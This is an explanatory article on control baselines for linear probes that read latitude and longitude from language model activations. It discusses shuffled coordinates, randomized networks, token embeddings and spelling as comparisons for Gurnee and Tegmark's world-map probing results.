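# Control baselines for latitude and longitude probes on language model activations

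## What a coordinate probe measures and what a control is for

A coordinate probe is a regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the place's name. Researchers commonly use probes to find out what information a model holds, such as information about grammar, emotions or the state of a board game. A probe can use a large model's activations to put thousands of towns, lakes and buildings on a recognizable map of the world, even though developers trained the model only to predict the next piece of text.

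Researchers disagree about what that map is evidence of. Text contains many hints about where places are, and a regression with enough examples can predict coordinates from hints that nobody would call a map. So before concluding that the trained model has learned geography, we need to know how well the same regression does on something simpler, such as an untrained network or a record of which words appear near which names. This comparison is called a control, or baseline.

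### From a name to a predicted point

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model therefore usually receives a name in several pieces. "Timbuktu", for example, might become three tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of the names in a large set of places and historical figures span more than one token, with a median of three, under the tokenizer of the open model Pythia-2.8B.

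For each token, the model looks up a learned vector called the token embedding. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, this vector has 4,096 numbers and is the same wherever the token occurs. The vector then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. This running total is called the residual stream. The probe uses its value for one token after one layer, which is called an activation.

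Coordinate probes usually take the activation at the last token of the name. The model processes text from left to right, so the last token is the only one in the name whose vector can draw on all the pieces. At layer 0, before any attention, that vector is just the embedding of the final fragment. Information specific to Timbuktu as a place can reach that position only in later layers.

The procedure that most later work follows comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran every name through the model and stored the activation at the last token for each layer. For n names and a vector length of d, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, has n rows and two columns, the true latitude and longitude. The probe is the set of weights Ŵ that solves a ridge regression:

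Ŵ = argmin over W of ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here W is a table of weights with d rows and two columns, one for each coordinate, and AW is the table of predictions those weights produce. The first term adds up the squared differences between true and predicted coordinates. The second adds up the squared weights and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets the size of the penalty on large weights. On the right, Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and the exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse. With λ at zero the formula is ordinary least squares, which has 4,096 weights per coordinate and will fit chance patterns in the training places. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the prediction for each training place using a fit to all the others.

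Once Ŵ is fixed, the probe predicts a new place's latitude as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in its activation, and its longitude as another weighted sum of the same numbers. Implementations such as Barenholtz's also fit a constant. The probe cannot multiply the numbers together or apply rules to them, so a linear probe's success suggests that the activations contain the information in a fairly direct form.

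Fitting the probe, however, uses the correct coordinates for most of the places. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), which reuses the same place names, describes the split as 80% of places for fitting and 20% for testing.

That paper puts each name inside a question, "Where is X in the world?", whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's standard set-up presents the name alone. The test set is a fifth of the places, or about 7,900 names for the full list. The split is random, so for most test places, the training set includes nearby places and others in the same country.

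### Scoring the prediction

The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true coordinates that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors on the test places, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the mean coordinate ȳ for every test place. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe whose total squared error equals that of the mean, and negative for a worse probe. Papers often report a single figure, the average of the R² values for latitude and longitude.

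A probe with an R² of 0.9 can still miss by hundreds of kilometres. R² is based on squared errors, so a value of 0.9 means the typical error is about √0.1, or 32%, of the spread of the places themselves, which are scattered over the globe. When Barenholtz repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B, the probe reached an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on 5,984 test places, with a median error of 758 kilometres, a little less than the distance from Paris to Berlin.

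Median error in kilometres is the middle value of the distances between predicted and true points. It shows how precise a typical prediction is, and a few very large errors barely change it, whereas they can strongly affect R². It also avoids two problems with scoring in degrees. Ten degrees of longitude span about 1,110 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60° north, yet R² counts them alike. A linear probe also treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180, so if it places a Fijian island at −178° instead of 178°, the error counts as 356 degrees, though the two points are a few hundred kilometres apart. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, passes on this objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

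Gurnee and Tegmark add a third measure because they think errors in kilometres are also misleading. They argue that a 500-kilometre error matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Their proximity error for a place is the share of entities whose predicted points lie nearer to that place's true location than its own prediction does. Zero is ideal and chance is 0.5. The measures can rank models differently. Averaged over countries, the proximity error on world places was 0.071 for both the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, while R² was 0.881 for the smaller model and 0.911 for the larger.

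### The study behind the dispute

Gurnee and Tegmark posted their paper in October 2023 and published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They built three sets of places and three of dated people, works and headlines. The world set has 39,585 names from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and includes populated places, natural features and structures, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. To exclude places too obscure to have appeared in a model's training data, they kept only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States set has 29,997 names, including counties, colleges and zip codes. The New York City set has 19,838, mostly schools, churches, transport facilities and public housing. The world set leans towards English-speaking countries because it comes from English Wikipedia, and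 Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it lists many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

They probed every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. R² rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the values at 60% of the way through each network, which is layer 19 in the smallest model. The first number in each cell is for the linear probe and the second is for a nonlinear one, a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

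| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

The nonlinear probe's R² is at most 0.02 higher than the linear probe's, and for New York it is lower. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space linearly, or at least in a linearly decodable way. R² measures error relative to the spread of places in each set, so New York's 0.359 means errors of about 80% of the spread within the city. These errors are small in kilometres, but within New York the probe is only modestly better than predicting the middle of the city every time.

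The dispute is over what the probe scores imply, not the scores themselves. Barenholtz, a critic of the original paper's interpretation, obtained 0.87 on coordinates for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.88 in the original. The conference version of the original paper reports evidence that language models learn "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world" rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". The October 2023 version made the stronger claim of "literal world models", which the conference version reduced to "the basic ingredients of a world model".

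The paper drew immediate objections. Marcus had little doubt about the results but denied that a correlation between activations and locations amounts to a map, and he pointed out that older, cruder text statistics also contain geographic information. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder was more favorable to the paper but found its result unsurprising for much the same reason. He thought similar studies should use baselines from the earlier work.

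Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes in several ways, but always on the trained model. They put different prompts in front of the place names and found that asking for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered accuracy noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less. They also reduced the activations to a few principal components, held out whole countries, and looked for single neurons that track location. Their plots by layer begin after the first layer, so they leave out the token embeddings, and Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static word vectors or randomized networks on their own lists of places. Readers can see that 0.911 is higher than 0.881, but not what score a system without the model's computation would get.

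Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had already made one such comparison in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all small by later standards, alongside Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. Their study covered 3,527 cities. Gurnee and Tegmark criticized it for using small models. Barenholtz writes that they also faulted it for covering only a few hundred cities, but that remark was about older studies of word vectors. In the October 2023 version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark put their advantage in labelled data at about tenfold, which fits 39,585 places against 3,527. The small models are a good reason to doubt what the study implies about large ones, but not to dismiss its Word2Vec results, which don't depend on the size of the language model.

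### What a control removes

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires knowing what else would have scored 87.8. A control provides this comparison by fitting the same probe to the same places with the same split, but on an input that lacks some feature of the trained model. Subtracting the control's score from the original score gives the residual accuracy, which can be attributed to the missing feature to the extent that nothing else differs between the two runs.

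Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real tags and 92.8% accurate on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the first could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorization. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26 for the linear one.

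Other controls replace the network with a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need to run their whole analysis on such a system to see whether it still returns a finding. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The paper adds that different controls test different things, so passing one is little evidence of passing the others. The main controls for coordinate probes are listed below.

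| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | What beating it would license one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled coordinates | The trained activations and the probe | The link between each place and its own location | The score reflects a real relation between activations and locations, and is not a product of the fitting procedure |
| Randomized network | The architecture, and the name's tokens in order | Whatever training put into the replaced weights | Training made location easier to read out |
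| Facts about the name | Spelling, length, how common the name is | Every learned vector | The activations carry more than the form of the name gives away |
| Token embedding | The trained model's own vectors for the pieces of the name | Attention and all later processing | The layers add location information, or bring it into a form the probe can use |
| Static word vector | Which words occur near the words of the name in a large corpus | Word order, context and the identity of the place | The activations carry more than fixed associations of the separate words |
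| Entity vector | Such associations for one identified place | The work of recognizing the place from its name | The activations carry more than that vector's associations with the right place |
| Country-mean oracle | Each place's true country | All differences of position within a country | The predictions contain position within countries as well as country membership |

The right-hand column is narrower than it may look, especially for static word vectors, which come from methods such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. A name of several words gets the average of its words' vectors, so "Long Beach" is the average of "long" and "beach", while "Paris" has a single vector for both the French capital and the town in Texas. Barenholtz calls static vectors a floor: whatever they achieve is available from fixed word associations, but a language model that beats them may simply have learned richer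 associations from more text. Entity vectors remove some of these limitations. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the articles connected with it. But entity vectors also have an advantage, because each is already tied to a specific place, and their training text is the same encyclopedia that supplied the list of places.

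A baseline also usually differs from the model in more than one way. A static word vector typically has 300 dimensions, while a Llama-2-7B activation has 4,096, so a regression on the activations has more features to use. Barenholtz therefore also runs the comparison with the activations reduced to 300 principal components. Some place names contain no word in a static model's vocabulary, so a fair comparison scores both sides only on the places both cover. Even after these adjustments, the two differ in amount of training text and in training objective, and subtracting the baseline's score from the model's cannot separate the effects of those two differences.

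The comparison with the country-mean oracle is also uneven, because the oracle is given the correct country, whereas a probe has to infer it from the activation and will sometimes get it wrong. A probe can therefore score below the oracle and still capture information about position within countries. The oracle is closer to what Belinkov calls a skyline, a measure of attainable performance, than to a lower bound.

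A tie between a language model and a static-vector baseline is less informative than a win for the model. If static vectors matched the model's decoding accuracy, the model might still have a map, but decoding accuracy could not distinguish it from a model without one. Even when a probe succeeds, researchers must consider carefully what they may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their own probes' high accuracy on new places means that location is linearly decodable, but does not imply that the model uses it.

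## Shuffled coordinates and randomly initialized networks

In the simplest control for a coordinate probe, the researcher randomly reassigns the true coordinates among the places, so that Timbuktu might get the location of Oslo, and refits the probe on the same trained model. Another control uses the correct coordinates but replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. A probe fitted to the trained model with the correct coordinates should beat both controls. But the shuffled control is so easy to beat that doing so shows little, and the difficulty of beating a random network depends on which of its weights are random.

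### Scrambling the answers

The shuffle comes from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The best possible score on such a task is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the others. Most words in ordinary text recur, so a probe that memorizes well can score very high. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

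Selectivity, the gap between the real and the random score, can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks because they always give a word the same tag, whereas in real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the ideal solver of a control task is therefore a pure memorizer, and that the task barely resembles language.

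Liétard and colleagues adapted the idea to geography. They randomly permuted the coordinates of their cities, trained a probe on the permuted data, repeated this ten times and averaged the errors. They then scored each model by its probe error reduction:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the permuted task)

The errors are average distances in kilometres. A score of 0 means the probe did no better with the real coordinates than with permuted ones, and 1 means it made no errors. With a linear probe on cities, the language models scored from 0.364 for GPT-2 to 0.555 for BERT-large, with Word2Vec at 0.498. These scores are not on the same scale as R², which uses squared errors. If a probe's errors are all half the size of the baseline's, its error reduction is 0.5, but its R² is 0.75.

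Every model comfortably beat the permuted coordinates, as one would expect, because each place appears in the data only once. In Hewitt and Liang's task, memorizing the training words helps when the same words appear in the test. But memorizing that Timbuktu has Oslo's coordinates does not help predict the shuffled coordinates of Nairobi.

By a rough calculation for the world list and Llama-2-7B, a probe trained on shuffled coordinates would have a test R² of about 0 or lower. There are about 31,700 training places, and the probe has 4,096 weights per coordinate. Without a penalty, it would fit chance patterns and reach an R² of about 4,096/31,700, or 0.13, on the training places. Those patterns would not hold for the test places, where R² would be about −0.15 if the activations behave like normally distributed data. With a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, the weights would shrink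 until the probe predicted close to the mean for every place, and R² would be close to 0. Subtracting this control from a probe's R² of 0.88 would therefore leave it almost unchanged.

The permuted error in effect measures how widely the cities are scattered over the globe, much as the denominator of R² does. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reflects the same thinking in its probes of models of simulated environments for physical quantities. For each quantity, it trains a single shuffled control, which never sees any model's activations, and compares every model's error with that control's. This design is reasonable only if the control's error depends on the quantity and not on the model.

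Shuffling is still a useful check on the procedure. It can expose test places that leaked into the training set, or a search through so many layers and neurons that some would correlate with location by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of the second problem in a randomly initialized BERT. Some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. These correlations were significant at the usual 5% level before correcting for the number tested, and shuffled labels would have produced about as many.

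A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign the random answers to something that many places share, such as a country. A researcher could move every country to a random spot on the globe while keeping each place inside its country. A probe could then learn the new positions from the training places and apply them to the test places, so its score would measure how well it can predict coordinates by recognizing countries. Permuting the coordinates of individual places removes this possibility, along with every other link between places and their coordinates. A probe that beats the permutation has therefore found some information about location, but possibly only the continent.

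### Which weights to randomize

A random network is a more informative control, because it can carry information about the names without having learned anything about the world. There are several ways to build one, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared four of them in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did not probe for coordinates, but their variants cover the main choices. In the table, "blocks" are the model's layers of attention and further processing, excluding its token embeddings.

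| Variant | Token embeddings | Blocks | What a coordinate probe could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything re-randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, matched in the same way | Which tokens the name contains |
| Blocks re-randomized | Trained | Random, matched in the same way | Which tokens the name contains, and what training stored in their embeddings |
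| Initial checkpoint | As they were before training | As they were before training | Which tokens the name contains |
| Fresh noise | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained | Little more than the number of tokens |

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each variant. These small networks break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, which was scored on how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained model, while the fresh-noise variant was near chance. Unlike the other variants, fresh noise gives a token a different vector each time it occurs. The features in random networks also tended to respond to just one token or a few, and unlike those in the trained model, they did not become more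 complex in later layers. The activations of a random network therefore preserve much of the information about which tokens it received.

Hewitt and Liang ran an early version of the second variant. They put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe on it tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was much lower for the untrained network (20.6 points, compared with 31.4), which suggests that its probe relied more on recognizing individual words. Training made more difference for grammatical dependencies, where accuracy was 79.9% for the untrained network and 84.5% for the second layer.

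*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes further controls of this kind, including partially trained models and random rotations of the activations. Rotation is not a useful control for a ridge probe that predicts coordinates. Multiplying every activation by the same rotation matrix leaves R² unchanged, because the probe can rotate its weights to match without changing its predictions or the size of the penalty. Rotation would test a claim that single neurons track location, since it mixes the neurons together.

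### Why random vectors can beat zero

A network with entirely random weights knows nothing about geography, but a probe on it can still have an R² above 0. The reason is easiest to see before any layers are applied. Suppose each token has its own fixed random vector, and the probe receives the average of the vectors for the m tokens in a name. If w holds the probe's weights for latitude, its prediction, leaving out the constant, is

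w·(e₁ + … + eₘ)/m = (s₁ + … + sₘ)/m, where sᵢ = w·eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector of the i-th token and sᵢ is a single number for that token. Fitting the probe therefore gives every token a latitude score, and the prediction for a name is the average of its tokens' scores.

Such scores can be surprisingly useful for real place names. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world list originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be a common state or country name. A probe on the average of all the tokens can still use "Iowa", and if the training places with that token are in the American Midwest, a new place with it very probably is too. "Station" also helps, because the list contains so many British railway stations.

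The probe cannot set all the scores independently. Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters, has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 768 weights have to produce 50,000 scores. It helps that long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with d numbers is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 768 numbers and 0.016 for the 4,096 of Llama-2-7B. Ridge regression can be rewritten so that the prediction for a new place depends only on how its vector a overlaps with the vectors aᵢ of the training places:

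ŷ = Σ αᵢ (aᵢ·a)

The αᵢ are numbers fixed during training. If the token vectors are random and have length 1, aᵢ·a is roughly the number of tokens the two names share, divided by the product of their token counts. The prediction for a new name therefore comes mainly from training names that share tokens with it. A regression on a table of which tokens occur in which names would work the same way. With 768 dimensions the match is loose, because small chance overlaps with the vectors of tens of thousands of training names add up, but it improves with more dimensions.

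Random layers distort this record of the tokens without erasing it. The residual stream carries each token's own vector forward, and random attention adds a random transformation of the earlier tokens' vectors. Even a probe on only the last token can therefore recover some information about the earlier ones.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make the general argument for vision models. Random features define a measure of similarity between inputs, and a linear probe with enough random features can read out any quantity that can be built from that measure. To illustrate this, they passed points in a square through 256 random cosine functions and then a small random network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the points' two coordinates with an R² close to 1, as well as it did from a trained network.

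Place names would not give such a result at any width, because neighbouring towns can have names with nothing in common, whereas neighbouring points in the simulation produce similar inputs. A random language network gives names similar activations when they share tokens, so a probe can recover location only to the extent that the tokens indicate it. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the network's features from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was about 1 for both the random network and one trained with a penalty on large weights, but the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one.

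On some tasks, token identity can be enough for a probe on a random network to match one on a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reinitialized BERT 100 times and trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from averaged activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. This is plausible, since a review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and an average of random word vectors still records that the word was there. On part-of-speech tagging, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

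### The test on Pythia-160M

The same paper, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, applies a random-network control to coordinates, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and Pythia-160M. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each place name and fitted a ridge probe to latitude and longitude. They repeated this with 100 networks that had random blocks but kept Pythia's trained token embeddings. They scored each probe by 10-fold cross-validation, testing it on each tenth of the places after fitting it to the rest.

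At layer 0, where the input is just the average of the trained token embeddings, R² was about 0.45. The random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The paper plots the trained model's R² at every layer and calls it a slight improvement over the random networks. In the final layers, the trained model outperformed the random networks with a Z-score of about 25.

The 0.45 comes from a more favorable set-up than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which used only the last token. An average over the whole name includes the "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County" without needing attention to carry it to the last token. Still, a linear probe can explain nearly half the variance in coordinates from the token embeddings alone.

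All 100 networks keep the trained embeddings, which place related tokens near each other, so the 0.38 does not measure how well a probe can do from token identity alone. If "Ohio" never occurred in the probe's training names, a probe on trained embeddings might still estimate its location reasonably well because its vector resembles those of "Indiana" and "Michigan". With random embeddings, the score for an unseen token would be noise. Only a network with random embeddings as well as random blocks would separate the contribution of token identity from that of similarity between embeddings.

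### A large Z and a small gap

The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score is just another draw from the distribution of scores for random networks. With B random networks, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the B + 1 draws, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. With B = 100, if no random network matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or 0.0099. If four do, p is 5/101, or 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and if five do, p is 0.059.

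With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, no matter how far the trained model outperforms them. If all 12 layers of Pythia-160M are tested, that is too large to be significant under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The p-value would have to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The paper does not define Z, but it is usually the trained model's score minus the average score of the random networks, divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. Z therefore reflects the trained model's margin, but a tiny difference in R² can produce a large Z if that standard deviation is small. It probably is small, because all the networks process the same names with the same embeddings, and each contains so many random weights that the effects of individual weights largely average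 out.

The table shows what a Z of 25 would mean for different standard deviations, which are hypothetical, taking 0.38 as the random networks' average.

| Standard deviation of the random networks' R² | Gap in R² at Z = 25 | Trained model's R² | Compared with 0.45 at layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.405 | Lower |
| 0.0028 | 0.07 | 0.45 | Equal |
| 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.505 | Higher |

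In all three cases the trained blocks are clearly better than random ones, but the trained model's final layer predicts location better than the embeddings it started from only in the last case. Random blocks damage the information in the embeddings by mixing in random transformations of it, so a trained model could beat them just by doing less damage. The paper concludes that Pythia-160M learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings, but the relevant score for this claim is 0.45, not 0.38.

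The random-block score also depends partly on the scale chosen for the random weights. If the weights were all close to zero, the blocks would add almost nothing to the residual stream, and the last layer would score about 0.45, like layer 0. Larger weights would add more noise and could lower the score. Heap and colleagues found that, on their own measures, networks with weights rescaled to match the trained ones behaved more like the trained model than networks at their original initialization did. A careful study of coordinates would report the scale of the random weights and compare the trained model with layer 0 as well as with the random networks.

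### Larger models

There appear to be no coordinate probes on fully randomized networks, and no random-block tests on models larger than Pythia-160M. These gaps matter because the baseline for a small model may not apply to a large one. A probe on longer random vectors can more closely approximate a full regression on tokens, so a fully random network as wide as Llama-2-7B should score higher than one as wide as Pythia-160M. Heap and colleagues saw a similar trend in their explanation scores, where random networks scored further below the trained model at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion.

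*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* tests whether larger models score higher because their activations are wider. The researchers joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length, and found that accuracy fell slightly. They took this as evidence that dimensionality alone does not explain the higher scores. However, this test cannot settle the question, because a linear probe on doubled activations can make exactly the same predictions as a probe on the originals, and no others. For ridge regression, doubling has the same effect as halving λ. A wider random network would be a better control because it gives the probe new directions to use.

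Indirect evidence suggests that random networks would still fall well short of Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz reduced Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 principal components and still obtained an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, so the high score does not depend on having 4,096 features. The average of the same model's token embeddings reached only 0.53 and 0.60. To match the trained model, random blocks would have to add a great deal to the information in the embeddings, but in Pythia-160M they removed some of it.

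## Token embeddings, spelling and name frequency

A place name often contains information about its location before a network processes it. "Novosibirsk" looks Russian, and "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the name of its state. A probe on a trained model should therefore beat predictions made from the name's token embeddings, spelling or frequency in text alone. In tests on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark collected, embeddings and spelling each explained more than half the variance in world coordinates on their own. Nobody appears to have tested frequency on its own.

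### Embeddings before any processing

Barenholtz fitted probes to the token embeddings of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. The table compares these probes with probes on layer 24, which did best in both models on a held-out part of the training places. Each cell gives R² for latitude, then longitude, on the same 6,690 test places.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
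| Average embedding of all tokens in the name | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Activation at layer 24 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The last token is a weak baseline because nearly all the names have several tokens, and a layer-0 probe on the last token alone predicts the same point for every name that shares that token. If "County" is a single token, for example, the probe predicts the same location for counties in Iowa and Romania. A model could beat this baseline by using attention to copy "Iowa" to the position of "County", without adding any knowledge of geography.

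Even so, the last token explains about half the variance. The ending of a place name can indicate where the place is. "County" suggests the United States, "shire" suggests England, and "abad" suggests Iran or South Asia. The last token seems to be less informative for personal names. When Barenholtz predicted historical figures' death years from Llama-2-7B's embeddings, the last token gave an R² of 0.31 and the average over the whole name gave 0.52. For places, averaging added only 0.04, so the last token holds most of the location information that a linear probe can get from the embeddings.

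Averaging lets "Iowa" affect the prediction, but the probe still has only one fixed score for each token. "Dallas" therefore pulls the prediction towards Texas just as strongly in "Iowa's Dallas County" as in any other name of the same length. The probe also has to use the same score for "York" in England and in "New York".

At layer 24, Llama-2-7B scores 0.35 higher for latitude and 0.28 higher for longitude than the average of its own embeddings. For Pythia-2.8B the differences are 0.24 and 0.19. Barenholtz concludes that most of the improvement comes from processing the name in context, not simply from combining its tokens. This is supported by the fact that the two models' embeddings score almost the same, yet Llama is about 0.1 ahead at layer 24. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama 2 models do better than Pythia models because they were trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than 300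 billion. If so, what Llama learned about places from the extra text does not show up in a linear probe of its embeddings.

The embeddings also carry more information about which continent a place is in than about where it is within that continent. With continent averages removed, predictions from Llama's averaged embeddings correlate with true latitude at 0.40 and true longitude at 0.17, compared with 0.80 and 0.50 at layer 24.

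### Clues in the list of places

Some of this success comes from the way Gurnee and Tegmark built the world list. Nearly 10,000 of the names include a state or province, often because the place was obscure or shared its name with others. Rewriting these names to put the state first, followed by a possessive "'s", may have added another clue. Wikipedia often includes a state or province in its titles for places in the United States, Canada and Australia, so a probe that uses all the tokens could learn to associate the "'s" with those countries.

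The list also reflects what English Wikipedia covers. Among the places whose names contain a word in GloVe's vocabulary, Barenholtz counts 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. Africa has fewer entries than Oceania despite having roughly thirty times as many people. On this list, an English-looking name is therefore a strong hint that a place is in one of a few countries.

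Types of place are unevenly distributed too, as with the British railway stations. The random split gives the test set the same imbalance, so a probe scores higher if it learns to associate "station" with Britain. The word would be almost useless on a list with equal numbers of stations from every country. R² therefore depends partly on the list, both for name-only predictors and for probes on trained models.

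Gurnee and Tegmark checked whether their probes depended on such associations by training without any places of one type and then testing on that type. They did this for the less common types, such as structures, but not for populated places, which make up most of the list. For Llama-2-7B, the average proximity error rose from 0.120 to 0.151, where chance is 0.5. The probe can evidently locate a station without being trained on other stations. The check does not rule out reliance on state names, which can occur in place names of every type.

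The table follows "Iowa's Dallas County" through the different predictors. It assumes that the tokenizer splits the name into "Iowa", "'s", "Dallas" and "County".

| Predictor | What it receives | What this suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token embedding | "County" | Probably the United States | Every county gets the same point |
| Average embedding | All four tokens, without their order | The central United States | "Dallas" pulls the prediction towards Texas |
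| Spelling | Short sequences such as "Iow", "owa'" and "Dall" | The central United States | Unrelated names can share letters |
| Frequency | One number | At most, a region that text covers heavily or lightly | Equally common names get the same point |
| Activation at a later layer | All four tokens in order, processed with trained weights | A county just west of Des Moines, if the model has learned about it | The training text may say little about the place |

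The modifier also helps the trained model, since attention can bring "Iowa" to the last token. Removing the state from these names would probably lower both scores, and the gap between them could grow or shrink. Scoring the other three-quarters of the list separately would show how well each predictor does without the modifier.

### Spelling

Places in the same region often have names from the same language, so their names share letter patterns. Fize, Moncla and Martins (2021), in *Deep Learning for Toponym Resolution*, note that many place names in south-west France end in "-ac" and many in Brittany begin with "tre-", which means a populated place in the local language. They trained a neural network to predict coordinates from four-character sequences. But the network also receives a second place name as context, such as "Texas" to show which Paris is meant, so its accuracy does not come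 from the spelling of one name alone.

Even single letters can help identify a place name's linguistic origin. *A Stochastic Analysis of the Linguistic Provenance of English Place Names* (2023) describes a classifier that uses features such as which letter is in each position. It learned that names ending in "-ton" are very likely to be English, without being set up to detect that ending. Because it treats each position separately, the "t" and "n" in "-tan" count towards an English origin just as they do in "-ton". Counting whole sequences of letters avoids this mistake.

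Adams and McKenzie (2018), in *Crowdsourcing the Character of a Place*, tested how well the spelling of a place name identifies its country. They used names from GeoNames, a database of more than 11 million places, to train a neural network that reads text character by character. With 100,000 names from each of 39 countries, the network chose the right country 70.2% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Classifiers based on whole words were right about 50% of the time, because few words recur across place names while prefixes and suffixes often do. The character network was right 29.3% of the time when choosing among 98 states, provinces and similar regions.

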